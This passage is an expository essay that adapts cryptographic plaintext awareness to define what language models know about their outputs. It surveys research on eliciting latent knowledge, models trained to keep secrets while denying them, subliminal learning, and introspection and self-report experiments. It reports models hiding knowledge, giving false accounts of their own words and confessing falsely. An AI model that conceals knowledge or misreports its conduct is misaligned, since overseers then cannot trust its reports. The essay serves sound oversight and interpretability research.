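Fujisaki, who had helped repair the proof for OAEP, built a definition on this observation. *Plaintext-Simulatability* (Fujisaki, 2004) argues that plaintext awareness is "unnecessarily" strong in most cases, because cryptographers use it only as a convenient way to prove IND-CCA2 security. Plaintext simulatability serves the same purpose without requiring the adversary to know the plaintext. Teranishi and Ogata describe it as a computational variant of plaintext awareness with a random oracle. The program that replaces the decryption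 oracle may give answers that differ from the true plaintexts, as long as no efficient attacker can detect the difference. Fujisaki proved that this weaker property still implies IND-CCA2 security.

The two notions also differ for schemes that someone might want to use. *Plaintext Simulatability* (Fujisaki, 2006) gives two schemes that are plaintext simulatable but not plaintext aware. It describes a construction whose ciphertexts are only as long as the message and the random string together, which leaves no room for redundancy like the zeros in OAEP. If different combinations of message and random string always give different ciphertexts, every string of the right length is a valid ciphertext. A creator can then output random bits without knowing the message they encrypt, so no extractor could reliably find it. A simulator can still answer the query with a random message if the real decryption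 would look just as random to the attacker.

Such schemes are the clearest evidence that resistance to chosen-ciphertext attacks does not require attackers to know the plaintexts of their ciphertexts. It is enough that attackers could have produced the decryption oracle's answers themselves. In 2004, Fujisaki expected that even plaintext simulatability is stronger than IND-CCA2 security, but left the proof as an open problem.

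## Defining what a language model knows about its own output

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text. To choose a token, the model combines the weights with the text so far, which begins with the user's prompt. This produces a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then a probability for each possible next token. The model usually picks one at random according to these probabilities.

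A language model can output a number, a proof or a piece of code, but the output alone does not show whether the model could report what it contains. Plaintext awareness suggests a precise definition, under which a model knows something about its output if a suitable extractor can recover it from a record of how the model produced that output. There appears to be no published comparison between plaintext awareness and the knowledge of language models, so the adaptation below is original analysis rather than established theory.

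Several papers from 2026 apply related parts of cryptography to AI. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes language models as "AIOracles", an abstraction for reasoning about how AI systems learn, answer queries and stay secure. *FlashProve-Next* concerns proofs that a company ran the model it advertises. Its extractor reads a table of hash queries, much as the OAEP extractor does, and recovers the weights and settings the company committed to. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, an extractor recovers a model from the program that certifies it. These last two extractors establish what a model's owner holds, not what the model knows.

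### The translation

| Cryptography | Language model |
|---|---|
| Ciphertext creator | The model |
| Ciphertext | The model's output |
| The creator's code | The weights and the software that runs them |
| The creator's inputs | The prompt |
| Random coins | The random draws that pick tokens |
| Values computed along the way | The activations |
| Overheard ciphertexts | Text in the prompt that someone else wrote |
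| Plaintext extractor | A probe, a fine-tuned copy or a follow-up question |

An extractor needs the weights, the prompt and the random draws to rerun a language model. These determine the activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so also giving the extractor the activations adds no information but makes the rerun unnecessary.

The three kinds of extractor differ in how much they can work out on their own. A probe is a small program, often a single linear formula, trained to read one fact from the activations. A fine-tuned copy is the model after further training to report such facts. It can do whatever the original can, and may also learn new things from the extra training. A follow-up question needs no new program, but it lets the model work out an answer it did not have when it wrote the output, and it depends on the model answering truthfully. Anyone who has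 the weights can also ask several questions separately, resetting the model each time to the moment after it finished writing, much as the extractor for Blum's protocol does with a prover.

Plaintext awareness is a property of an encryption scheme and covers every efficient program that might attack it, whereas a language model is a single program of fixed size. Cryptographers define efficiency in terms of the security parameter, which a single model does not have, so a definition for models has to set the limit as a specific number of steps, as Bellare and Rogaway did in 1994. It also has to fix the extractor before anyone draws the prompt, and require the extractor to succeed on most prompts of a given kind. Otherwise, someone could wait for the output, find the answer by other means and write it into the extractor's code.

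### A number with two prime factors

Suppose a user asks a model for a 2048-bit product of two primes, and the model prints such a number, N. Whether the model knows the primes p and q depends on where N came from.

If the model picked two 1024-bit primes and multiplied them to get N, its record contains both, perhaps in written working that the user never sees. An extractor can collect every number in the record and check whether it divides N. Checking a million numbers would take a few seconds. Any divisor other than 1 and N reveals the factors, so the model knows them even if it never outputs them.

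If the model copied N from a document in its prompt, the record contains the digits of N and no other information about p or q. Unless the factors are stored in the weights, an extractor would have to factor N, which is usually estimated to take about 2^112 steps. So the model does not know the factors. The same is true of a model that recites RSA-2048, a well-known challenge number whose factors nobody has published.

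Both histories can lead to the same 617 digits, so nobody can tell them apart from the output. Nor does the form of the output guarantee that the model knows the factors. About one in three million random 2048-bit numbers is the product of two 1024-bit primes, so a model that printed random digits would occasionally produce one by luck. In a plaintext-aware scheme, the format of a valid ciphertext makes the chance of such luck negligible, so a proof can cover all creators at once, whereas for N someone has to examine the individual run.

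The case is harder if the model calls a separate program that picks the primes, returns only their product and deletes them. The model's own record then lacks the factors, but the combined record of the model and the program contains them. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar difficulty with secret keys. Cryptographers usually assume that a person who can use a key could also hand it over, but trusted hardware can let someone use a key under set conditions without learning it. A definition of a model's knowledge therefore has to state which tools count as part of the model. An ordinary calculator is less of a problem, because the model has to write out p and q for it to multiply. The log of requests to the calculator is the closest counterpart to the list of hash queries in the 1994 definition.

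### Why the extractor's effort needs a limit

Suppose the model prints 3599. The square root of 3599 is just under 60, so an extractor that tries the 17 primes up to 59 will find that 3599 = 59 × 61. The extractor needs only the number, so it would succeed whether the model had multiplied 59 by 61 or copied 3599 from a document.

Under the cryptographic definition, the model knows the factors in both cases, since a slight change to its program would make it print them. This definition works well for a security proof but is less useful for finding out what the model had worked out when it printed the number.

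One remedy is to limit the extractor to less work than finding the answer from scratch would take. This is easy for the 2048-bit number, because 2^60 steps are more than enough to search the record but too few to factor N. For 3599, the limit would have to be below 17 divisions. A more natural limit is the amount of computation the model itself used, but that is surprisingly large. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 2 × 10^14 arithmetic operations to write a thousand tokens, and a good factoring program could factor a 90-digit number with that many operations.

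Another remedy is to run a second extractor with the same budget that sees only the output, and to count as the model's knowledge only what the first extractor recovers and the second cannot. If the model multiplied p and q to get the 2048-bit number, only the extractor with the record succeeds. If the model copied the number, both fail. Both succeed with 3599, so its factors don't count as known even if the model multiplied them. This comparison measures how much the record adds, while the cryptographic definition measures what the model could output, so they give different results whenever a fact is easy to work out.

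### Content and implications

The content of an output is what it states or encodes under some agreed way of reading it. Its implications are whatever else follows from it. The content of N is a particular number, and its implications include its factors and the fact that it is odd. A program that copies g^x knows which number it has printed, but it may be unable to compute the implication x, even though g^x determines x.

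Some implications are much closer than others. The model that copied N can find its last digit or its remainder on division by 9. It cannot find (p − 1)(q − 1), the quantity from which the owner of an RSA key derives the private exponent. The model that multiplied the primes needs only two subtractions and one multiplication to get it. (For 3599 it is 58 × 60 = 3480.)

Encryption shows that the boundary between content and implications depends on the reader. A recipient with the private key can read the plaintext as the ciphertext's content, but for a bystander it is an implication that cannot feasibly be computed. Plaintext awareness avoids this issue by using the same question for every ciphertext, which is what the recipient would read. A model's output has endless implications, so a definition for models has to take the question as an additional input. Under such a definition, a model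 can know the answer to one question about its output but not to another.

The limit on effort must also apply to all the steps to an answer combined. If every consequence one easy step away from something known counted as known, the conclusion of a million-step proof would count too. Suppose a model copies a login program that hashes the password and compares the result with a stored value. It may be able to explain every line without knowing which password the program accepts. A model could also produce an identical program by choosing the password first and computing the stored value from it, in which case it would know the password.

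### Overseers and ascribed beliefs

AI researchers have studied the problem as one of supervision. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that rewards a weaker agent A for an output y and tries to make the reward reflect the output's true value, U(y). This works if B's reward is an "efficient" estimate relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict the direction of B's error. The condition resembles PA2, where an extractor may give wrong answers as long as no polynomial-time program can detect them.

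B can be more capable than A and still make inefficient estimates. If the true value of N depends on whether its smaller prime factor ends in 7, an agent that multiplied the primes knows the value, while a much cleverer overseer that sees only N has to guess. The version of *informed oversight* on the forum LessWrong discusses letting B see A's thought processes, so that B can use all of A's information. It says B would then need to understand something about A's mental architecture. In cryptographic terms, B would receive the creator's coins but would still need an extractor that suits that creator.

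Paul Christiano attempted a more general definition in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). It compares a question-answering system A with an arbitrary computation C. In the practical version, A may use C as a hint, for example by consulting the weights and activations of a neural network, and should be only slightly more powerful than C. A is "ascription universal" if, for every C, it is at least as well informed, from the standpoint of some onlooker, as any beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to C. For example, if A puts the chance of rain at 90 percent and C puts it at 20, an onlooker who learns both figures should settle on 90, and should keep trusting A over C whatever else the onlooker learns about the beliefs of A and C.

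One of Christiano's ways of ascribing beliefs to a program is to look at how its behaviour depends on the facts. If a program C outputs 1 when given 113327, and would have output 0 if that number were composite, then C "knows" that 113327 is prime. The example of the copied number shows why this needs a restriction. If N had different factors, it would be a different number and the model would have printed something else, so the output depends on p and q even when the model merely copied it.

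Christiano requires that a reasonable ascription not do the "hard work" itself. This rules out crediting the copier with p, because getting from N to p is all hard work. The requirement serves the same purpose as a limit on the extractor's effort, but Christiano gives no measure of work and relies on examples. In one, a program simulates a room containing Alice and Bob atom by atom. Someone might ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to the program, even though it computes only with atoms. Christiano concedes that it is unclear whether this is reasonable. *Nuances with ascription universality*, a reply to his posts, also asks what "any other way of ascribing beliefs" should include.

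A commenter on Christiano's post raised the more basic objection that outputs alone do not determine what a program believes, so the interpreter supplies the beliefs. In a separate exchange, about whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about addition, Christiano wrote that he does not assume there is a fact of the matter. Someone may say that such a program has views about which sums are beautiful, but this makes the program no harder to match, because only the real work it does can make its beliefs accurate. This position is enough for his purpose of ensuring that A misses nothing useful. It does not settle whether a given model knows a given fact, and Christiano writes that he has "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief".

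His definition also requires one family of systems to work for every computation, which makes it closer to the universal extractor of 1994 than to the 2004 definition. Cryptographers still use both forms. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) requires a single extractor for all provers, while *PoCoFL* (2026) allows a different extractor for each adversary. The second form is enough for questioning one particular model.

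### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. If it forecasts a picture of a safe diamond because a thief will have tampered with the camera, it seems to know about the tampering, although the picture does not show it. Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

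The reporter corresponds to a plaintext extractor with access to the activations. Each model gets its own reporter, but a single training strategy has to produce a good one for whatever model emerges. The 2004 definition is weaker, requiring only that an extractor exist.

Christiano and colleagues fear that training will produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video, instead of a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's own representation of events into an answer. The two agree whenever people judge correctly, so examples that people can label with confidence do not distinguish them. If people were the only judges, a human simulator could pass a test like PA2, because no judge would notice its errors. Such errors are harmless for encryption, but the researchers want to prevent them because the reporter could say the diamond is safe when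 it is gone.

Anyone with the private key can compare an extractor's answer with the true plaintext, and anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying. But many claims about the world have no comparable check, so developers can score a reporter only on cases they already understand. A good score on those cases doesn't establish what it will report on others.

Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that use a lot of computation, to separate the model's knowledge from the reporter's own reasoning. An honest reporter can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while a human simulator has to work through the scene again. This is similar to limiting an extractor's computation. Their counterexample is a predictor so large that translating its inferences takes more computation than imitating a person. If it had 10^13 internal variables, for instance, answering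 almost any question might require consulting a great many of them. The penalty would then rule out the honest reporter and allow the human simulator.

Checking that a reporter's answers depend on the predictor's internal state does not solve the problem either. The Alignment Research Center ran a competition for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses the state as a random seed to pick one of the stories a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers vary with the predictor's state without conveying anything the predictor knows.

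Christiano and colleagues listed signs that together suggest a model knows an answer, and left the final decision to human judgment rather than a formal definition. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and that this correlation helps the model perform well in training. Read loosely, this sign would imply that the copying model knows the factors of N, because N is perfectly correlated with them and the model needs N to copy it correctly. A human judge would presumably reject that conclusion, and Christiano and colleagues note that an AI system could not feasibly infer the plaintext of a ciphertext it observed. But their list has no condition on how hard the correlated feature is to decode.

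Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a formal version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, a diagram of which variables influence which others, with probabilities attached. An answer is honest if it is the most probable value given the agent's causal model and what it has observed. In their example, a weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but not sunshine. If asked whether the sun was shining, the reporter answers honestly by giving its best guess.

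The definition assumes that every agent uses its causal model optimally, and it explicitly ignores differences in computing power. An ideal reasoner that sees N and understands multiplication would assign probability one to the correct factors, so an agent that copied N would count as believing that p is a factor. For the same reason, the definition cannot distinguish having g^x from having x. It suits cases in which agents lack information, as astronomers did before they saw Neptune through a telescope.

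### Observers who see only the text

The main theorem of Friedl and colleagues concerns training that rewards answers an evaluator judges correct. In their example, an agent learns to predict whether code is correct by training on a human engineer's labels, which are always right. Predicting the truth earns the same reward as predicting the engineer's verdict, but the two policies give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training does not favor one capable agent over another that behaves the same way, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator, even when the evaluator made no mistakes during training.

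Dent argued that a plaintext extractor must see more than the ciphertext, since otherwise anyone could use it to decrypt messages. The theorem's conclusion is similar, but it rests on the fact that an agent's behaviour in training does not determine which policy it learned. The theorem shows that this kind of training cannot guarantee honesty, but not that dishonesty is likely.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem with supervising a model from its finished text alone. As the model writes, its computation contains signals that help distinguish grounded answers from fabricated ones, such as how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, but the usual interface discards them. An extractor that received these signals would have information that a reader of the text lacks, as the definition requires, but that alone would not show that the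 signals answer the question at hand.

Follow-up questions can recover some of what a model knows without access to its internals. In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), a program questions a model about a subject over several turns, splits the replies into statements and removes duplicates. It stops when, for example, a turn adds fewer than three new statements, or after 15 turns. The paper calls the resulting knowledge boundary "pipeline-dependent", meaning a different procedure might put it elsewhere.

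That caution follows from the form of the definition. A model knows something if some extractor within the limit can recover it, so a single successful extractor proves knowledge. The failure of a particular extractor proves little, because showing ignorance requires ruling out every extractor within the limit. This is possible for the copied N under the standard assumption that factoring is hard, since any extractor that worked would be a fast factoring program. Nobody has a comparable argument for most questions about a language model.

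### Ranking answers and reading activations

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. A scoring function uses the model to give each candidate answer a number, and the model's knowledge of a fact is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs. Scoring each answer by the probability that the model would generate it orders three pairs correctly, while scoring with a probe orders all eight correctly.

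The definition distinguishes external scoring functions, which use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, from internal ones, which may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function beats every external one by a clear margin. Gekhman and colleagues report such gaps in all three models they tested. Their internal function is a linear probe, trained separately for each model on data that excludes the facts under test, so the probe cannot supply answers it has memorised.

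The definition sets no limit on how much computation a scoring function may do, though a linear probe can do little. A more important difference from plaintext awareness is that the candidates come from outside the model. Given N and a list of possible factor pairs, a model that can multiply reliably will rank the right pair first, even if it copied N and could never have found the factors. Under the definition, the model would therefore count as fully knowing them. Cryptography relies on problems like this, whose answers are easy to check but hard to find. Recognition may be a reasonable standard for facts about buses, because no such calculation on the candidates would reveal the right one.

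Gekhman and colleagues also leave implications out of their definition. They acknowledge that knowing Paris is the capital of France may require knowing that Paris is in France, and suggest that later definitions could test related facts too.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) contains the closest match to the cryptographic definition. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli ask models whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Under their definitions, a model knows the verdict at a given layer, or stage of its computation, to the degree that a linear observer can predict the verdict from the activations there. The model expresses the verdict to the degree that its answer predicts the verdict.

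Restricting the observer to linear formulas addresses the problem of 3599. The premises and the conclusion already determine whether the conclusion follows, so an observer with unlimited power could work it out from the prompt and would find "knowledge" in any model that preserved the text. A linear formula can do almost none of that reasoning. Villuri and colleagues also compare the probe with predictions made without internal access, using word overlap between premises and conclusion, a separate text-encoding program, and the model's own scores for YES and NO.

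The last comparison separates three explanations for why a model's answers are no better than chance. If its score for YES minus its score for NO tends to be higher for valid conclusions, the verdict has reached the output, but the model's threshold for answering YES is in the wrong place. If the probe can predict the verdict but the scores cannot, the model has computed the verdict, but it has not reached the output. If neither can predict it, a linear observer has no verdict to find. Villuri and colleagues found that most of the knowledge that looked hidden in their logic task was already present in the scores.

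A linear observer can also miss something that a cryptographer would count as knowledge. Suppose a model's activations store each bit of p as two random-looking bits whose XOR is that bit. No linear formula can recover p from them, although a program could print p with one extra operation per bit. Allowing the observer that operation would fix this case, but an observer with more operations can also work out more answers without the activations. With 17 divisions, for example, it can factor 3599.

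## Experiments on whether models know what their outputs contain and imply

Decrypting with the private key shows whether an extractor's answer is right, but most questions about a language model have no equivalent check. Several research groups have therefore trained a fact of their choosing into a model, so that they know the right answer when they try to extract it.

### Models that keep a secret

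Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they have it:

- The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes the word.
- The second follows an instruction hidden in the prompt in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like a random string of characters.
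- The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender, but denies knowing the user's gender.

The secret word appears nowhere in the first model's prompt or training data, so the model had to infer it from 300 conversations in which an assistant gave hints. The training worked, since each model did about as well on tasks that require the secret as the original model did with the secret written in its prompt.

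The extractor combines a technique for obtaining evidence from the secret-keeping model with a smaller language model, the auditor, which guesses the secret from that evidence. In the simplest technique, the experimenter writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In another, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. Other techniques read the model's activations. The logit lens, for example, converts the activations at a middle stage of the computation into the words the model would be most likely to write if the computation stopped there.

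For comparison, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor only a prompt and the model's reply, which puts it in the role of the second extractor proposed in the previous section, the one that sees the output but not the record. On ordinary prompts, where a reply can give the secret away, evidence from the activations raised the auditor's success in most settings. The same kind of evidence from the original, untrained model did not help, except with Base64, some of which that model could already decode.

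When the prompt was a direct request for the secret, the first two techniques revealed the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time. Guessing would get the gender right half the time, and the auditor had five attempts at the instruction. These models had the information even though their answers were denials.

Almost every technique failed to recover the secret word, although the model had clearly learned it, since it could give good hints. Cywiński and colleagues found that training had strongly suppressed the English word, and that asking for it in another language worked noticeably better. The techniques that read activations failed for a different reason. A model can refuse a direct demand without using its secret, so the activations during a refusal often hold no trace of the word, even though the weights still do.

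A successful extraction shows that the information was available, provided that neither guesswork nor the visible output can explain the success. A failed extraction is weaker evidence that the information was absent. In the secret-word experiment, the model had the word, but some techniques could not extract it and others were applied where it was absent. Cywiński and colleagues knew the model had the word only because they had planted it. An auditor who had only the failed attempts might have concluded that the model had no secret.

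A better extractor can succeed where an earlier one failed, so researchers keep building better ones. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to read another model's activations and answer questions about them, such as what the secret word is. This extractor takes the question as an input, as a definition for models requires.

### What a list of numbers contains

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through text that has no apparent connection with it. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public:

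1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, and had it continue 30,000 lists of random numbers.
2. They discarded badly formatted lists and kept 10,000 of the rest.
3. They trained a copy of the original model, the student, on these lists.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal. As a control, they asked a second student, which they had trained on numbers from a model without the instruction.

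With Qwen2.5-7B, students named several of the animals more often than the control did. The effect was larger for politicians. The student of a teacher that favored Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. But some students became less likely to name their teacher's favored animal, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

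Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from control lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and they concluded that the two sets were not meaningfully separable.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) got a different result with a stronger extractor, which tries to recover the teacher's instruction from only the lists and the original model. They proved that, with unlimited data and under mild conditions, no other instruction predicts the numbers as well as the one the teacher received. Trying every possible text is infeasible, so their method first adjusts 128 artificial tokens, which need not correspond to any words, until the model predicts the numbers well. It then asks the model to put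 these tokens into words, and builds up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that predict the numbers best.

They ran this method five times for each of four animals, and 18 of the 20 recovered instructions named the right animal. Seven other search methods never named the right animal, although several found strings of gibberish that improved the predictions. The model's average prediction error was 0.523 with no instruction, 0.437 with the recovered instruction and 0.410 with the teacher's instruction, so the recovered instruction gave about three quarters of the improvement that the teacher's did. Hu and colleagues did not include the panda, the animal on which the classifier failed, but they used the same model and a similar procedure. The classifier therefore probably failed because it was weak, not because the lists lacked information.

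This result is evidence about what the lists contain, but it provides little evidence about what the teacher knew. The extractor used only the teacher's output and the original model, which acts somewhat like a decryption key. The teacher could have named the animal by reading its own prompt, even if it couldn't find any sign of the animal in the numbers. These experiments did not show that a teacher can find such a sign.

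Hu and colleagues also recovered the animal from lists that had almost no effect on students, including those of two Llama models. Training a student can therefore also fail to extract a preference that the list reveals. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which takes less computation than full training because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained instead. It also usually disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. One student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under the same prompt but in only 0.9 percent under Qwen's usual prompt. A tester who used Qwen's usual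 prompt would have missed the preference.

Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as a fragile by-product of LoRA. Hu and colleagues produced the effect in the Llama models by training only the table that converts tokens into numbers, which suggests that it doesn't require LoRA.

A student's weights can reveal more than its answers. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists from teachers that each preferred one of three animals or one of three colours. Their extractor, the weight lens, needs neither the lists nor any conversation with the student. For each of 12,688 English words, it measures how strongly the LoRA correction pushes the model's activations in the direction associated with that word. The teacher's preferred animal or colour ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them.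 In the other six cases, a closely related word ranked above it, with "kitten" ahead of "cat" for all five cat students and "turquoise" ahead of "teal" for the sixth. The lens did no better than chance on random corrections or on students whose teachers had no preference.

Among 30 animals or 30 colours, the lens ranked the right one first for 25 students. Ranking the same options by the probability that the student would name them as its favourite put the right one first for at most 17. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares a model's word predictions before and after training, similarly finds "cat", "kitten" and "furry" in a model trained only on numbers.

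These extractors identify a topic, but finding "cat" in a model's weights does not establish that the model likes cats. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they love in 39 percent of their answers, almost as often as the students of cat-loving teachers (42 percent) and far more often than the original model (8 percent). The attitude did carry over for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65 percent of answers when their teachers loved it and in 3 percent when their teachers hated it.

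The extractor in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) put the right word among its top five for all 32 students with simple word preferences. When the trait was sycophancy, a habit of telling users what they want to hear, the extractor detected that the student was unusual but could not identify the habit, because no single token stands for it.

### Words put in a model's mouth

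In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models can tell their own words from words that someone else inserted. The experimenter shows the model a sentence and asks what word comes to mind, but fills in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. The experimenter then asks whether the model meant to say that word or said it by accident, and models typically answer that it was an accident.

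A model could reach this answer by working out from the conversation what it would have said, or by using its activations from when it was about to reply. To distinguish the two, Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations on the original sentence, leaving the visible text unchanged. Over 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the inserted word less often with that word's pattern added than with no added pattern or the pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the right pattern only after the inserted word had no similar effect.

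In this experiment, the extractor is a follow-up question, and the model's answer depends partly on the record of its earlier computation. Someone who saw only the text could not have noticed that the record had been changed. The change also led the model to say, falsely, that it had chosen the word, and sometimes to invent a reason for having thought of bread. A model can therefore have access to its own record and still give a wrong account of what it did.

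Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test on eight models without altering their activations. They used questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text presented as the model's own, usually arguing for the other answer, and asked the model whether it had written all the text. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions that opposed its preferences as not its own, depending on whether they were reasoning, the start of an answer or a whole earlier reply. It never disowned text it had written. With the most effective questioning, it identified 95 percent of the inserted reasoning, so the earlier result greatly understated what it could detect.

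In a quarter of the trials with inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference but still claimed the reasoning as its own. Across all the models, how often a model returned to its original preference was almost unrelated to how well it recognised insertions.

Other results in the same work are reasons for caution about the successes. On records of programming tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful work as their own. Some of GPT-5.2's messages contained hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by mistake. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue, and its answers changed substantially when Wang and colleagues removed them. Any careful reader of the raw text could have used the same clue, so success based on it is not evidence that a model consulted its own record.

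*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a similar doubt about another of Lindsey's tests, in which the experimenter adds a pattern to the model's activations and asks whether it notices an injected thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeed about 20 percent of the time, with almost no false alarms. Singh and colleagues added trials that used an odd prompt to push the model towards a concept without directly altering its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Lindsey's control with unrelated words makes this explanation less likely for the "bread" experiment, but the model may still have judged the word by how surprising it was, without checking anything like an intention.

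Replications of the injection test show that its results depend heavily on the extractor. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) finds evidence of introspection in open models even after extra controls, but the results are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's default answer is that no concept was injected, but the probabilities behind that answer show that the model registered the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a version of the test in which light additional training raised detection to as much as 95.5 percent. Singh and colleagues exclude such models because the training may teach a new skill rather than reveal one the model already had.

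Models also react to their own text when nobody asks them about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was more certain of the next word when reading its own answers. The effect was near zero in the smallest models and largest in those with around 70 billion weights. Models use a different internal mechanism when they explicitly report that someone has inserted text.

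This may help explain some apparently conflicting results. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models that had to identify which of ten candidates wrote a text did little better than chance. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained classifiers on models' activations that clearly separated a model's own news summaries from human ones. The second task is easier, and the classifiers may have detected the style of machine-written text in general, so this result does not show that a model knows which text is its own.

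### What models report about their own behaviour

A security flaw is an implication of a program because the code determines it, whether or not the author knows about it. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling them it was insecure, and found that the models then described themselves as writing insecure code. The extractor is again a question, and the answer goes beyond anything stated in the training examples. But the answer is general, so a model could give it without being able to find the flaw in a particular program, much as a person may know that they make spelling mistakes without being able to spot them.

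Later work suggests a simple mechanism. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) induced such self-descriptions by applying the smallest possible LoRA correction to a single layer, and reproduced the full effect by adding one fixed pattern to the activations. If training adds much the same pattern whatever the model is writing, that pattern can affect both the code and the answers to questions about it, so the model could describe its code correctly without examining it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that self-descriptions get worse when a behaviour appears only after a particular trigger, as one would expect if they depend on a pattern that is always present.

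Another difficulty is that training a model to describe itself can change the behaviour it is meant to describe. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which argues that models' self-descriptions are mostly generic, trained several models to predict their own acquiescence, or tendency to agree. Their predictions improved greatly, but the training also changed how much they agreed. A fine-tuned copy can therefore be a poor extractor for the original model.

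OpenAI has trained models to confess when they have broken their instructions. A confession is evidence of a violation only if the model would not have confessed without one. *Did you lie?* (2026) measured how often models confess to traits they had not been trained to have, asking 40 questions about each trait. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0 to 2.5 percent.

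Suppose that 10 models in 100 invent citations and that all 10 answer "yes" when asked whether they do. If 20 percent of the other 90 also answer "yes", they add 18 false answers, and nearly two thirds of the "yes" answers are false. At 2.5 percent, they add about two. A correct "yes" is therefore a much weaker result than a correct secret word, which a model is unlikely to produce by chance.

### Questions a model cannot answer

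The 1994 definition required a plaintext extractor to recognise invalid ciphertexts as well as decrypt valid ones. A factual test can make a similar demand by rewarding a model for answering "I don't know". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* does this with what were originally 6,000 questions from six fields. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. The right answers are known even though the facts are not planted, because they come from published sources.

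The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it either answers wrongly or declines. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gives 200 wrong answers and declines the other 200, its rate is 50 percent.

A low rate shows that a model usually declines when it would have been wrong, but a model that declined every question would score zero even if it could not tell which questions it would get wrong, so the rate is informative only alongside the number of correct answers. A high rate is harder still to interpret, because the model may have had no sign that its answers were wrong, or it may have had one and guessed anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded guessing. Separating these possibilities would require another extractor, such as a probe that predicts from the activations whether an answer will be wrong.

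### Whether planted facts are too easy to find

Planting a fact gives researchers a known answer, but it may also make the fact unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly trained models with the models they came from. An automated investigator could identify the subject of the training from the differences in activations, even on unrelated text. These differences were "artificially strong" compared with those that realistic training on varied data would leave.

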